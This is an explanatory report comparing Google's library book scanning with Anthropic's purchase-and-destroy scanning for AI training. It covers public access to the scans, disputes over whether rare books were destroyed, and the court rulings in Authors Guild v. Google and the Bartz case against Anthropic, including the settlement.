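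Google's photographs miss many of the same things, but a scholar can ask for the book if the library has kept it. Andrew Stauffer, a literary scholar at the University of Virginia, started Book Traces in 2014 to find nineteenth-century library books with readers' notes and keepsakes in them. He worried that libraries would discard these copies because a scan of another copy was online.

Far less is lost when somebody cuts up a mass-market paperback from 1995. Thousands of nearly identical copies exist, and few have notes that a historian would want. Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* accepts that losing any one copy is no tragedy, but argues that ordinary books are collectively valuable as evidence of what people bought and read in a given decade. Its examples include a 1991 manual for the word processor WordPerfect. The argument is more convincing for software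 manuals, which few libraries keep, than for popular novels.

### Who can use the files

Anyone can search the text of Google's library scans. If a book is out of copyright, they can usually read and download all of it. In the United States in 2026, that includes everything published before 1931. For most later books, Google shows only snippets unless the rights holder allows more.

Anyone with an internet connection can search the collection, but they can read much less of it. Fortune (2017) called it "a present day Library of Alexandria", accessible from anywhere with an internet connection. Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written* points out that the vast majority of the books are still in copyright but out of print. A search can show a reader that one of these books discusses feathers on page 212, but the reader may still have to find a library that owns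 it.

The libraries did more with their own copies of the scans. In 2008 the University of California and a group of Midwestern universities, including Michigan, founded HathiTrust to store them together. It now holds more than 18 million volumes, most of them scanned by Google. Searching an in-copyright book in HathiTrust gives the page numbers where a word appears, but no snippets of the text. People who cannot read ordinary print because of a disability can get the full text through a member library. HathiTrust's reviewers search old copyright records for American books whose owners never renewed the copyright, and open those books to everyone.

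When the pandemic closed libraries in the spring of 2020, HathiTrust let their users read in-copyright books online if their library had the book in print. Only one person at a time could use the scan for each printed copy. The libraries could organise this themselves because they had insisted on getting the files. They would also still have the scans if Google lost interest in the project.

Google's word-frequency tool, the Ngram Viewer, gives people another way to use books they cannot read. Google counts how often each phrase of up to five words appears in the books published in a given year, and divides that by the total number of phrases of the same length. If "natural history" appears 3,000 times in a year's books, and those books contain 100 million two-word phrases, the chart shows 0.003% for that year. Google leaves out phrases that occur in fewer than 40 books, which keeps the data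 manageable and makes it hard to reconstruct any one book from the counts. Researchers can download the counts for their own analyses.

Anthropic offered the public nothing similar, and only its staff could use the central library. Copyright law would have prevented the company from posting most of the scans online. But Anthropic could have built a search index, as Google did, or asked a library to keep a copy of the files.

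The public does benefit indirectly, through Claude. Bruggeman quotes Melanie Walsh, an information scientist at the University of Washington, who suggested that obscure academic books might have more impact as part of a Claude model than they would otherwise. She may be right, since some of these books had sat unsold for decades. But Claude's users usually can't tell which books influenced an answer, or check the relevant page. The public also got nothing from scans of books that Anthropic never chose for training.

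Authors also have no way to look up whether Anthropic cut up their books. Anthropic catalogued its purchases, and the court established that they included all nine titles by the authors who sued, but there seems to be no public list. The settlement's searchable list covers the pirated downloads. HathiTrust, by contrast, publishes an inventory of every volume it holds, including who scanned it. Goldin (2026), who trained as a librarian, writes in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* that no record shows which titles were taken, and considers this a new kind of loss because nobody can prove it or trace it to anyone. Anthropic's catalogue and the court's finding show that this goes too far.

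### The dispute over rare books

In July 2026, posts claiming that AI companies were destroying rare books spread widely online. The news site TechRadar's story, *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026), went further than most, with a headline about "ultra-rare books" and a summary about "centuries-old book volumes that survived wars".

The best-documented check of the claim is Snopes' *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including rare titles?*, for which reporter Anna Rascouët-Paz read hundreds of pages of Anthropic's internal documents. In an email exchange that began on 27 August 2024, Turvey told Wonder Book, a bulk bookseller, that "less common books are a great place to start". He did not define "less common". By October, according to an internal memo, Anthropic had already bought millions of books, and Turvey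 may simply have wanted titles that the larger suppliers could not provide.

In a 211-page document about the process, Rascouët-Paz also found a link to a category called "Antiques and Collectibles", and could not tell whether it meant antique books or books about antiques. It almost certainly meant books about antiques, because the link led to the Book Industry Study Group, whose categories sort books by subject. The category would include a new guide to collecting teapots but not a 1790 sermon.

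Anthropic told Snopes that none of its programmes "buy and destroy 'rare' or 'antiquarian' books". A reader complained that the fact check contradicted this denial, and Snopes (2026) described its follow-up in a newsletter of 16 August. Rascouët-Paz asked Anthropic to define "rare", and the spokesperson first resent the same statement. When pressed, the spokesperson distinguished between books that are "rare and valuable", like collectibles, and books that are harder to find, such as professional and reference works. Snopes thought this distinction left Anthropic free to buy scarce books that no collector wanted, and kept its rating of "mostly true".

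In the book trade, price doesn't always reflect scarcity. A signed first edition of a bestseller may be expensive even though thousands of copies survive, while a technical report from 1975 may be cheap and almost impossible to find. Anthropic's denial covers books like the first edition but not those like the report, so the denial and Turvey's email can both be true.

Snopes's rating is reasonable for the claim as a whole, because the documents clearly show that Anthropic bought and destroyed books on a huge scale. The evidence that the books were rare is much weaker and consists mainly of the phrase "less common". Snopes first promoted the check with a headline about "rare titles", but the wording seems to have changed since. By the end of August, Media Bias Fact Check's *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including uncommon titles?* (2026) listed what appears to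 be the same check under a headline that fits the evidence better.

Little evidence supports the claim about centuries-old books. Brown, in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, reports that Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined a "book" as a work with an ISBN, a system that began in about 1970. That would include a modern reprint of an eighteenth-century book but not an original copy. The definition doesn't establish which books Anthropic bought, but it fits what is known about the company's suppliers, which sold used books by the tens of thousands.

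Anthropic employees also discussed approaching the New York Public Library or "a new library that is chronically underfunded" as sources of books, according to the *Washington Post* report excerpted by infoDOCKET (2026). A research library would have had much scarcer books than a used-book warehouse. The *Post* could not establish whether Anthropic acted on any of these ideas.

Some of the best-known stories about rare books involve other companies. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, interviewed an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem who had received a request for 3,001 titles from 2077AI, not Anthropic. Most of the titles were academic books published in 2020 and 2021. In *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, 404 Media followed a tracking device to Amazon's site in Las Vegas, which is good evidence that Amazon, an AI developer, bought rare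 books.

Booksellers who received bulk orders in 2026 mostly describe ordinary stock. A New York dealer told Hell Gate that the buyers were not after special first editions, apart from one signed book of poems by Larry Levis (*The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*). A bookseller quoted by FlowingData said the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. These accounts are weak evidence about Anthropic, since the buyers are usually anonymous. The Atlantic, in *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026), could not establish how many of the orders came from AI companies.

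Nobody has shown that Project Panama destroyed antiquarian books, but it did seek out less common ones. Outsiders cannot tell how scarce those books were because no list of titles is public.

### Books that were going to be thrown away

Anthropic's defenders point out that people throw books away all the time. Bruggeman notes that librarians regularly remove old, damaged and little-used books to make room for new ones. In San Francisco, administrators sent a few hundred thousand library books to landfill after finding that a new building was too small for them. Bruggeman used to buy leftover books at library sales and resell them online, and found that 60 to 70 percent of a typical haul was not worth listing.

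Booksellers told Brown much the same thing. One said that four in five of the books sold to bulk buyers had gone unsold for at least 15 years, and that the shop would almost certainly have thrown them out or given them away. If Anthropic bought a book that the seller was about to pulp, cutting it up changed very little, except that somebody got some use out of it.

But that defence is weaker for a title with few surviving copies. A seller in South Africa told Brown that without the bulk orders, "volumes of Afrikaans poetry, apartheid history, obscure local histories" would have gone to the dump. Some of those may have been among the last copies for sale. Books can be both unwanted and scarce, and a dealer clearing shelves has no particular reason to check how many copies are left.

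Bruggeman cites Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold* (2001), a book about American libraries that microfilmed their bound newspapers and got rid of the originals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, library after library did this between the 1950s and the 1990s, even as the originals became dangerously rare, until some newspapers no longer existed on paper anywhere. The microfilm was often poor, but readers could at least consult it. If Anthropic cut up the last copy of a book, the public would have neither the paper nor the scan.

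How likely is that? Four books that Brown sold to buyers he believes were AI companies give some idea. They brought in $439 altogether:

- *Analytical Characterization of Aluminum, Steel, and Superalloys* (2006)
- a 1981 catalogue of theses on the languages of the Pacific and South-East Asia
- a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in western New Guinea
- a first edition of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, a children's book in a series by Dr. Seuss's publisher, priced at $150

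In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Downtown Brown, he said that one of the four was still in print and another was a somewhat scarce collectible, presumably *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*. He had been selling the only copies of the other two on the market. Under Anthropic's distinction, those two would be hard to find rather than rare. Four books from one dealer are a tiny sample, and Anthropic may not have been among the buyers, but they show that the loss of a book could easily matter to a scholar even if no collector cared.

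Brown also expects libraries to preserve almost all of the books that AI companies scan. A book that disappears from the market is therefore seldom lost, though a reader may have to travel to see it or borrow it through another library. The chance that any one company destroys the last copy of a book published since 1970 is probably small.

The loss of scarce books grows with the number of companies scanning them. Google could scan a book once and share the file with several libraries. AI companies keep their scans to themselves, so each one needs its own copy to cut up. If ten copies of a book are for sale and five companies each buy one, half the supply is gone. Brown estimates that AI companies may have destroyed more than 50 million books. He bases this partly on the scanning company ARC Document Solutions, which advertises a rate of two million books a month. That is the most Anthropic's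 contractor proposed to scan in six months. Brown's figure is a rough extrapolation, but even a much lower one would make Project Panama only part of a larger loss of scarce books.

The Demand Progress Education Fund and its allies have raised a related concern about competition. They asked the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, to investigate whether bulk scanning protects the companies that did it first, because the supply of text written before AI is limited. *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, replies that the danger is overstated and that destructive scanning is an efficient way to turn paper into usable text. Efficiency is a good reason to cut up a common paperback, but when only a handful of copies of a book are left, a company could afford to scan slowly or give the book to a library and still have the text it wanted.

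Some of the booksellers Brown surveyed refused all the bulk orders, and others cancelled orders for books they thought too rare or important to risk. By contrast, Ken Gloss of Boston's Brattle Book Shop said in Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books* that he did not want to control what people buy.

One seller could not decide whether to keep an uncommon book on Chicana anarchism for a future activist who might read it, or sell it so that at least one AI model might learn something about a subject its training data barely covered. She would not have had to choose if the scanning had been non-destructive, because the book would have survived.

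### AI training on Google's scans

Google's scans have also become training data. In May 2024 the historian Dan Cohen proposed in his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, that libraries run a collection of digitised books for AI researchers, including those at universities, non-profits and small companies. He called Google's 40 million scanned books a valuable asset.

In June 2025, Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which has funding from Microsoft and OpenAI, released Institutional Books 1.0, a dataset of books that Google had scanned from Harvard's library. Harvard, like Michigan, had its own copies of the files. The team began with 1,075,899 volumes, used HathiTrust's copyright records to pick out those in the public domain, and cleaned up the OCR text. That left 983,004 volumes containing about 242 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process.

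A developer can therefore train a model on nearly a million printed books without buying, cutting up or pirating any of them. But the dataset would not have replaced Project Panama. Most of Harvard's books are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and a model trained only on them would learn nothing about recent science. Anthropic was buying books published since about 1970, nearly all of them still in copyright.

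It is less clear what Google has done with its own copies. The historian George Dyson visited the company in 2005 and reported that one of his hosts said the books were being scanned for an AI to read. But this was one employee's remark, made long before today's language models existed. Asterisk calls it "likely" that Google gives its own models full access to most of the archive. This is a guess, though a plausible one, since Google already has the files and competes with companies that spent heavily to get similar ones. If it is right, Google, like Anthropic, has trained its models on the full text of in-copyright books without asking the authors, though the libraries still have the paper copies.

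## Why the courts allowed Google's scanning

The courts let Google scan library books without the authors' permission because Google used the scans to help people find books and showed too little of any one book to replace it. The case took more than ten years, partly because the two sides spent several of those years on a settlement that the trial judge rejected.

The Authors Guild, an association of writers, and several individual authors sued Google on 20 September 2005. Three of the individuals were still in the case at the end: Jim Bouton, who wrote *Ball Four*; Betty Miles, who wrote *The Trouble with Thirteen*; and Joseph Goulden, who wrote *The Superlawyers*. A group of publishers brought a related case. Google did not deny copying the books without permission. Its main defence was fair use.

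### The rejected settlement

The two sides began negotiating in autumn 2006 and submitted their final agreement to Judge Chin in November 2009. According to his opinion, reprinted in the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), the 166-page agreement would have let Google sell subscriptions to its database, online access to individual books, and advertising beside their pages. Google would have set aside $45 million for the books it had already scanned and paid at least $60 for each one whose rights holder made a claim. From later sales and advertising, it would have kept 10% for its costs and passed on 70% of the rest, so rights holders would have received $63 of every $100.

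Under the settlement, Google would have needed the owner's permission to show any of a book that was still in print, but it could have shown and sold an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. A class action settlement binds every class member who does not opt out, so authors who had never heard of the case would have licensed Google to sell their out-of-print books.

Chin rejected the agreement on 22 March 2011 because it would "simply go too far". The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the settlement also covered the sale of whole books, which Google's lawyer said the company would not have tried to defend in court. Chin accepted that a class action could settle claims about what Google had already done, but he did not think it could also set up a new business using the property of people who had never agreed to take part.

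One of the many objectors, a writer from Texas, cited *Dust and Snow*, a memoir her grandfather self-published in 1988. He had since died, and his three daughters owned the copyright. Google would probably have failed to find them and treated the book as an "orphan", one whose owner cannot be traced. Chin also worried that the settlement would make Google the only company able to sell orphan books without fear of a lawsuit, because only Google had copied books in bulk without permission. He thought Congress should decide who looks after such books.

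Chin suggested a version of the settlement that covered only authors who opted in, but the two sides could not agree on one. The original settlement would have given both sides more than the litigation did. The authors lost and received nothing, and Google won the right to run a search engine for the books but not to sell them.

### The trial ruling and HathiTrust

Chin (2013), in *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*, decided the fair use question without a trial because nobody disputed the facts. He found that Google's purpose strongly favoured fair use, because it had turned the text of the books into an index. The nature of the books also favoured fair use, since all were published and about 93% were non-fiction. Copying entire books counted slightly against Google. He also found that the effect on the market strongly favoured Google, because people who discover a book through a search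 may click on a link and buy it.

He had little evidence for that last point. The Authors Guild's *Reply Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2014) objected that Google had not shown that its project led to a single book sale, although the company surely counted clicks on its links to shops. The appeals judges later ruled for Google without relying on any increase in sales.

Before they did so, the same appeals court decided a case that authors brought against HathiTrust, the libraries' shared store of scans. *2nd Circuit Issues Its Fair Use Ruling in Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (McNamara, Steinman and Schary, 2014) lists the three uses in dispute: a searchable database, full text for people who cannot read ordinary print, and copies for preservation. On 10 June 2014 the judges ruled that the first two were fair and sent the third back to the trial court to decide whether these plaintiffs could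 sue over it. The Authors Guild later settled that part of the case.

The judges did not consider providing full text to disabled readers transformative, because it served the author's original purpose of having the book read. They still ruled it fair, so a use can be fair without being transformative. They found the search database transformative, however, and HathiTrust had built it largely from Google's scans. The Google appeal differed in two important ways: Google was a business, and it showed snippets, while HathiTrust gave only page numbers.

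### Why Google could copy whole books

Judge Pierre Leval wrote the Google decision for a unanimous three-judge panel. He had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 law review article, according to the Association of Research Libraries (2015).

The authors argued that a transformative work must contain something new, as a parody does, and that Google had added nothing to their books. The Second Circuit judges replied that the reason for copying matters more, and that Google had copied the books to provide information about them through searches and word-frequency charts. They had "no difficulty" finding the search function highly transformative.

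That purpose also explained why Google copied whole books. If Google had scanned only the first half of *The Feather Thief*, a search for a word that appeared only in the second half would wrongly leave the book out, and the counts for other words would be too low. Copying the whole book was therefore "literally necessary" for the search to work. It also mattered to the courts that Google kept the complete copy to itself.

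The second factor, the nature of the books, made no difference. Chin had counted it somewhat in Google's favor because most of the books Google copied were non-fiction, but the appeals judges did not. They treated all three plaintiffs' books as factual and wrote that their view would have been the same for fiction.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Authors Guild argued that other appeals courts would have ruled differently. One had ruled against a company that showed two-minute clips of Disney films with links to shops, and another against a copy shop that sold book excerpts to students. A third had found that a university's use of excerpts, posted online for its classes, was not transformative. But two appeals courts had approved a plagiarism checker that stored whole student papers and an image search that displayed small copies of photographs.

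These cases conflict less than the Guild suggested. Students used the excerpts for reading, which is what the authors wrote the books for. The film company's case is a closer parallel, because the company also claimed to give people information about the originals. But two continuous minutes give a much better sense of a film than a few scattered lines give of a book.

### Why snippets did not replace the book

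Snippets were harder to defend than the index because they showed the authors' own sentences. The judges thought snippets made the search more useful. Someone looking for books about Einstein's theories might find one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, but could skip it if a snippet showed that Einstein is the author's cat.

Google had also made it difficult to read a book this way:

- Each snippet was an eighth of a page, or three lines on a page of 24.
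- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book, and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even on another computer, brought up the same three.
- Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all that a reader wanted.
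- From 2005, it removed any book from snippet view if the rights holder asked.

In a 240-page book, Google would withhold 24 whole pages and an eighth of each of the other 216, which is equivalent to another 27 pages. The total is 51 pages, or just over 21% of the book. The judges put the figure at about 22%, and the authors complained that anyone who kept searching could see the remaining 78%.

The authors' lawyers employed researchers to test how much of the plaintiffs' books they could see by running searches. After weeks of searching, the researchers had seen less than 16% of each book, mostly in scattered fragments. The judges thought the order of the words mattered at least as much as the number, since even a complete book would be a poor substitute for the original if its words appeared in alphabetical order. They added that a continuous block of 16% would raise "a very different question".

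But the Authors Guild pointed out that readers often consult non-fiction for one piece of information, such as what Bouton wrote in *Ball Four* about the baseball player Steve Hovley. If a snippet contains it, they have no reason to buy the book.

The judges accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. They gave the example of a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. But the year is a fact, which copyright does not protect. This factor would favor the authors only if snippets significantly harmed the market for the authors' own wording.

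This answer works better for Roosevelt than for Hovley, because someone looking up Hovley may well want to read Bouton's own description. The judges thought three lines would rarely satisfy such a reader, but they had no data on how often that happened. The Guild fairly objected that Google, which had to prove its defence, had supplied none. The researchers' weeks of searching still show that using snippets to read more than a few lines works very poorly and costs more than buying the book.

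### The licences that authors might have sold

The authors also said they had lost the chance to charge for searches. When Google began scanning, Microsoft and Amazon were digitising books too, but only with permission or when the books were out of copyright. The Guild argued that companies might have come to pay for the right to index books and show extracts if Google had not started doing so without paying.

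Both sides risked circular reasoning about lost fees. If courts counted every lost fee as harm, hardly any copying would be fair use, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the author of a possible fee. But if courts counted only the fees that people already pay, a company could prevent a market from developing by copying first.

The judges considered what a licence would pay for. The existing schemes that the authors cited let people read substantial parts of a book, which Google's search did not. An author has no exclusive right to provide information about a book, so nobody owes a fee for telling the public which words are in it. The judges contrasted snippets with telephone ringtones, which are also short extracts, although companies do license them. A ringtone plays the best-loved part of a song because customers want to hear it, whereas a snippet shows whatever text surrounds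 the search term.

### Profit, hackers and the libraries' copies

Google was earning more than $50 billion a year from search advertising when the authors appealed, while the American publishing industry took in less than $30 billion. The Authors Guild argued that such a company could afford to pay. It wanted damages, continuing royalties and better security, and did not ask the court to shut Google Books down.

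The two sides disagreed about whether Google made money directly from book searches. The judges wrote that Google showed no advertising to people searching the books, but the authors said that a search for "Steve Hovley" had produced at least four advertisements beside the results. The outcome did not depend on this. The judges accepted that Google wanted to make a profit and might benefit indirectly by attracting more people to its search engine, but they gave more weight to its purpose and to the fact that its search did not provide a real substitute for the books. In 1984 the Supreme Court had said that all commercial copying is presumptively unfair, but Leval called this "enormously overstated".

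The judges took the argument about hacking more seriously. A company could lose its claim to fair use if it stored its scans so carelessly that thieves could put the books online. But Google kept the scans on computers closed to the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' own security expert had praised Google's systems, and the authors could not point to any theft. They cited Google's warnings to investors about possible breaches, but the judges saw these as a routine legal precaution.

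Libraries had downloaded at least 2.7 million of Google's files. The plaintiffs described these as "currency" that Google exchanged for access to the libraries' collections, and argued that this purpose had nothing to do with search. They also cited the copy shop case, in which the judges had refused to let a business rely on its customers' educational purposes.

The Second Circuit judges answered that each library already owned the books Google scanned for it. The HathiTrust ruling had established that a library could lawfully scan its own books to run a search service, so it could also have Google make the scans. Contracts such as Michigan's required the libraries to obey copyright law and keep the files from the general public. If a library broke those rules, the authors could sue it.

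The Authors Guild objected that many of the libraries belonged to state universities, which cannot be sued for damages in federal court. This was a weakness in the judges' reasoning, though the plaintiffs had no evidence that any library had misused its files.

### Whether it mattered that the books went back

In finding fair use, Chin and the appeals judges considered what Google did with the scans and what the public could see. They did not cite the return of the paper books as a reason. The authors complained that Google had neither bought nor licensed the books, and returning them to the libraries did not address that complaint.

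Ownership of the physical books mattered only to the courts' analysis of the libraries' digital copies. Chin reasoned that these copies did not replace sales because the libraries "owned the books already", and the appeals judges relied on the same fact.

If Michigan had let Google cut up its books, the reasoning about search and snippets would have been the same, because someone searching for "feathers" would have seen the same few lines. The library's digital copy might have been harder to defend, since it would have replaced the book on the shelf instead of making it searchable.

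Chin listed preservation among the project's benefits because scanning would save the contents of old, out-of-print books that were falling apart in library stacks. Google could have provided that benefit even if it had thrown away the paper books, as long as it kept the scans and let people search them.

### The limits of the ruling

Leval opened the decision by writing that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use", and the judges approved snippet view only "as presently designed". They wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had put the complete scans online. Longer extracts or weaker security could also have changed the result.

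The courts did not decide whether Google could use the scans for every internal purpose. The Guild's petition quoted a 2008 prediction that Google's engineers might use the books to build translation and voice recognition software. The decision covers search, snippets, the word-frequency charts and the libraries' copies. It does not discuss training AI, so it neither allows nor forbids Google to train a language model on the scans. A company that wants to rely on the decision to justify training has to argue that training resembles search and that the finished model shows the public no more of the books than snippets do.

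On 18 April 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear the authors' appeal (Fortune, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Google Book-Scanning Case*, 2016). Publishers Weekly noted that few observers had expected the Court to take the case after two unanimous appeals rulings. The justices gave no reasons, and declining an appeal does not mean they agreed with the decision. In the Authors Guild's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Fair Use Finding* (2016), the Guild's president called the refusal "a colossal loss" for authors. Its general counsel stressed that the appeals ruling depended on Google's display limits and security, and promised to watch whether Google and the libraries kept to them.

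## Why a court allowed Anthropic's scanning

Judge Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought because each scan replaced a printed copy the company already owned, and because Anthropic did not share the scans outside the company. He allowed training for a different reason, and he did not excuse the pirated copies.

Anthropic had asked Judge Alsup to treat all its copying as one use, the training of language models. On that view, downloading a pirated book and scanning a purchased one were both steps towards training, so if the training was fair, the steps were too. Alsup agreed with the authors that keeping a permanent library was a separate use. He relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which requires judges to assess each use of a work separately and to look at what the copier did rather than what it intended. In the Bartz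 order, he therefore applied the four fair use factors separately to three uses.

| Factor | Training models on books | Replacing purchased books with scans | Keeping pirated copies in the central library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the books | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Harm to the market | For | Neutral | Against |
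| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup decided this without a trial, on an early motion by Anthropic, so he had to resolve any doubt about the facts in the authors' favour. He assumed, for example, that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word, and still ruled for the company on training and on scanning.

Alsup did not decide whether copies made from the central library for purposes other than training were fair use, because Anthropic had avoided giving the authors details of them. "Hundreds of engineers" could open the library, and some had made such copies.

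### Training on the books

Engineers made a working copy of each book they chose for training, removed clutter such as headers and page numbers, and converted the remaining text into numbers. Software then copied those numbers repeatedly during training. Anthropic said it could not practically estimate how many copies this produced.

Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative" because the models used the books to produce different writing. He compared it to a person reading the modern classics, memorising them and then writing in a blend of their styles. Copyright law does not forbid that, and he considered it unthinkable to charge readers each time they drew on a book they remembered.

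The authors argued that the law should not let computers do everything people may do. They cited a Delaware case in which a company had trained an AI tool to find court opinions, competing with an existing search tool. The judge in that case had not considered the use transformative. Alsup thought that case was different because the tool did not write anything new.

The authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, which helped Anthropic. The company had put filters between the model and its users, and Alsup compared these to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that the authors would have a different case if infringing text reached users.

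The authors also predicted that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing books. Alsup accepted the prediction for the sake of argument but said they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write. The comparison ignores scale, since a class of children cannot write thousands of books for paying customers, but his legal point does not depend on it. He read copyright law as protecting authors from copies of their work, not from new work that competes with it.

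The judge also rejected the authors' argument about lost licensing fees. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but ruled that authors had no right to be paid for fair use.

### The four factors for the purchased books

The training ruling could not justify all of the scanning, because Anthropic had used only a fraction of its scanned books in the two training sets described in the Bartz order and planned to keep the rest. Alsup gave a narrower reason for allowing the scanning, which covers every purchased book, whether or not Anthropic trained a model on it.

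The authors did not deny that Anthropic had paid for the printed books. They objected only to the change of format and seem to have said little about it, since Alsup cites just two pages and a footnote of their brief on the point.

Alsup first considered the purpose of the copying. Anthropic had bought the books "fair and square", and the first sale rule allowed it to keep them on shelves for as long as it liked. Scanning converted them to a form that took up less space and that its staff could search. Alsup reasoned that an author's creative work does not include how much room a book takes up or how easily someone can find a word in it. He described storage and searchability as "physical properties of the frame around the work" or as information about the work. He therefore considered the format change transformative even if no training followed.

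Alsup then checked whether Anthropic had taken anything that the law reserves for authors. The most obvious was the right to reproduce a book, because a scan is a copy. On that point he wrote: "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other." Authors also control adaptations, but Anthropic had neither added nor removed content. The Second Circuit had listed e-books as an example of an adaptation, which could have counted against Anthropic, but the plaintiffs had told the court that they were not making that claim. Finally, authors control the distribution of copies, and Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic had shown, given or sold a scan to anyone outside the company.

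Alsup assumed that Anthropic gained something from the scans, since a business would not otherwise have made them. He did not think this mattered much unless the company was exploiting a right that belonged to the authors. The authors said they might have charged more for digital copies than for printed ones. Alsup accepted that they could have, but quoted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Kirtsaeng* that copyright does not include a right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

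The nature of the books counted slightly against Anthropic because some were novels and the company wanted all the books for the quality of their writing.

The amount copied favoured Anthropic, even though it had scanned every page. The scans were meant to replace the printed books, and half of *The Feather Thief* would not replace the paperback. Judge Alsup found no "surplus copying" because the company no longer had the printed book.

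On market harm, the judge assumed that the authors had lost sales because Anthropic would have bought new digital copies from them if it could not have scanned used books. He still counted this factor as neutral, because he did not think the law entitled authors to sell a second copy to somebody who was only changing the format of the first. The authors also warned that a digital file is easier to leak than a printed book. But after months of exchanging evidence, they had found no sign that Anthropic meant to pass on its scans or could not protect them, and they could sue separately over any leak.

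When Alsup weighed the factors together, he based his decision on two facts: "the purchased print copy was destroyed and its digital replacement not redistributed." Destroying the books therefore helped Anthropic in court. Google had returned the books it scanned, but that made no difference to the ruling on its search engine.

### Counting the copies

Alsup wrote that Anthropic's format change was "even more clearly transformative" than Google's scanning, because in Google's case the number of copies "went up by at least one".

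If the University of Michigan had lent Google its only printed copy of *The Feather Thief* to scan, there would have been three copies afterward: the library's printed book, the library's digital copy, and Google's digital copy. Anthropic started with one printed copy and ended with one PDF.

This count leaves out the many copies made for training and the pirated copies Anthropic already had, which Alsup dealt with separately. It also leaves out any copies the scanning contractors might have made, a possibility he noted but neither side had raised. His comparison concerns only the change from paper to file, so it does not mean that Anthropic had a better case than Google overall.

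The two courts also called scanning transformative for different reasons. The Second Circuit approved Google's extra copies because the public could use them to find books. Alsup approved Anthropic's scans, which gave the public no information, because they did not increase the number of copies in existence.

In discussing Anthropic's pirated books, the judge compared the company unfavorably with Google. Google had worked from copies that libraries lawfully owned, put its scans directly to fair uses, and kept the files secure. He wrote that Anthropic's library copies "lacked internal controls limiting access and use".

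Alsup named two cases besides Google's in which the number of copies had risen. One was the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that people could record television programmes to watch later. The other, *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, is a surprising choice because the copier lost. The oil company Texaco had paid for scientific journals for its central library, and its researchers made extra copies of articles to keep at their desks. Pierre Leval, who later wrote the Google decision, ruled against Texaco as the trial judge in 1992, and the Second Circuit upheld his ruling in 1994.

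Texaco lost its case, though Alsup's sentence about the number of copies could give the impression that it won. He relied on a remark about something Texaco had not done. Leval had written that if the company had copied a purchased article onto microfilm to save space, this "might" have been a persuasive transformative use. The appeals judges also said that reducing bulk might have tipped the first factor towards Texaco if that had been its main purpose.

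Anthropic's scanning is much closer to the microfilm example than to the desk copies. But neither court had to decide whether copying onto microfilm would have been fair, so their remarks about it are not binding, even in New York. Those remarks also concerned only the first factor.

Alsup used the rest of *Texaco* against Anthropic. He thought it showed that a company cannot excuse every copy it keeps by pointing to an impressive use of some of them. Texaco had at least bought the journals in its central library, while Anthropic had paid nothing for its pirated books.

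The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings Alsup did have to follow, had considered format changes in a case against Napster, a music-sharing service. Napster argued that its users were only moving music they already owned into another format. The judges rejected this because the service gave strangers access to the files. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's one-for-one replacements, which stayed inside the company, with the millions of copies that Napster's users had shared.

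### From the pirated library to a settlement

All four factors counted against the pirated copies. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought, so each download displaced a sale. Its own lawyer said at a hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". Buying a printed copy later did not undo the infringement, though Alsup thought it might affect the damages.

The judge doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it used the file only for a fair use and then deleted it. He did not need to decide this, because Anthropic had kept its pirated files for other purposes. The copyright lawyer Sookman pointed out that the ruling therefore left open whether piracy purely for training could be fair use.

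Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. Under US law, the owner of a registered copyright can choose damages within a fixed range instead of proving an actual loss. The range runs from $200 per work, for someone who reasonably believed the copying was fair, to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. In a second order, on 17 July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed owners of the pirated books to sue as a group. Anthropic had warned that it could face the maximum for five million books, which would come to $750 billion. It asked the Ninth Circuit to review the order, but the two sides agreed to settle in August, before the appeals court had decided whether to review it.

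Under the $1.5 billion settlement, Anthropic pays about $3,000 per book, roughly four times the usual minimum of $750, and must destroy the pirated files. Anthropic had downloaded seven million files, but the settlement covers only 482,460 books, partly because some files were duplicates. It also excludes books whose copyright wasn't registered in time, which Writer Beware notes left out a large number of authors.

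Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired, according to the Associated Press. His successor on the case, Judge Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the deal as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case.

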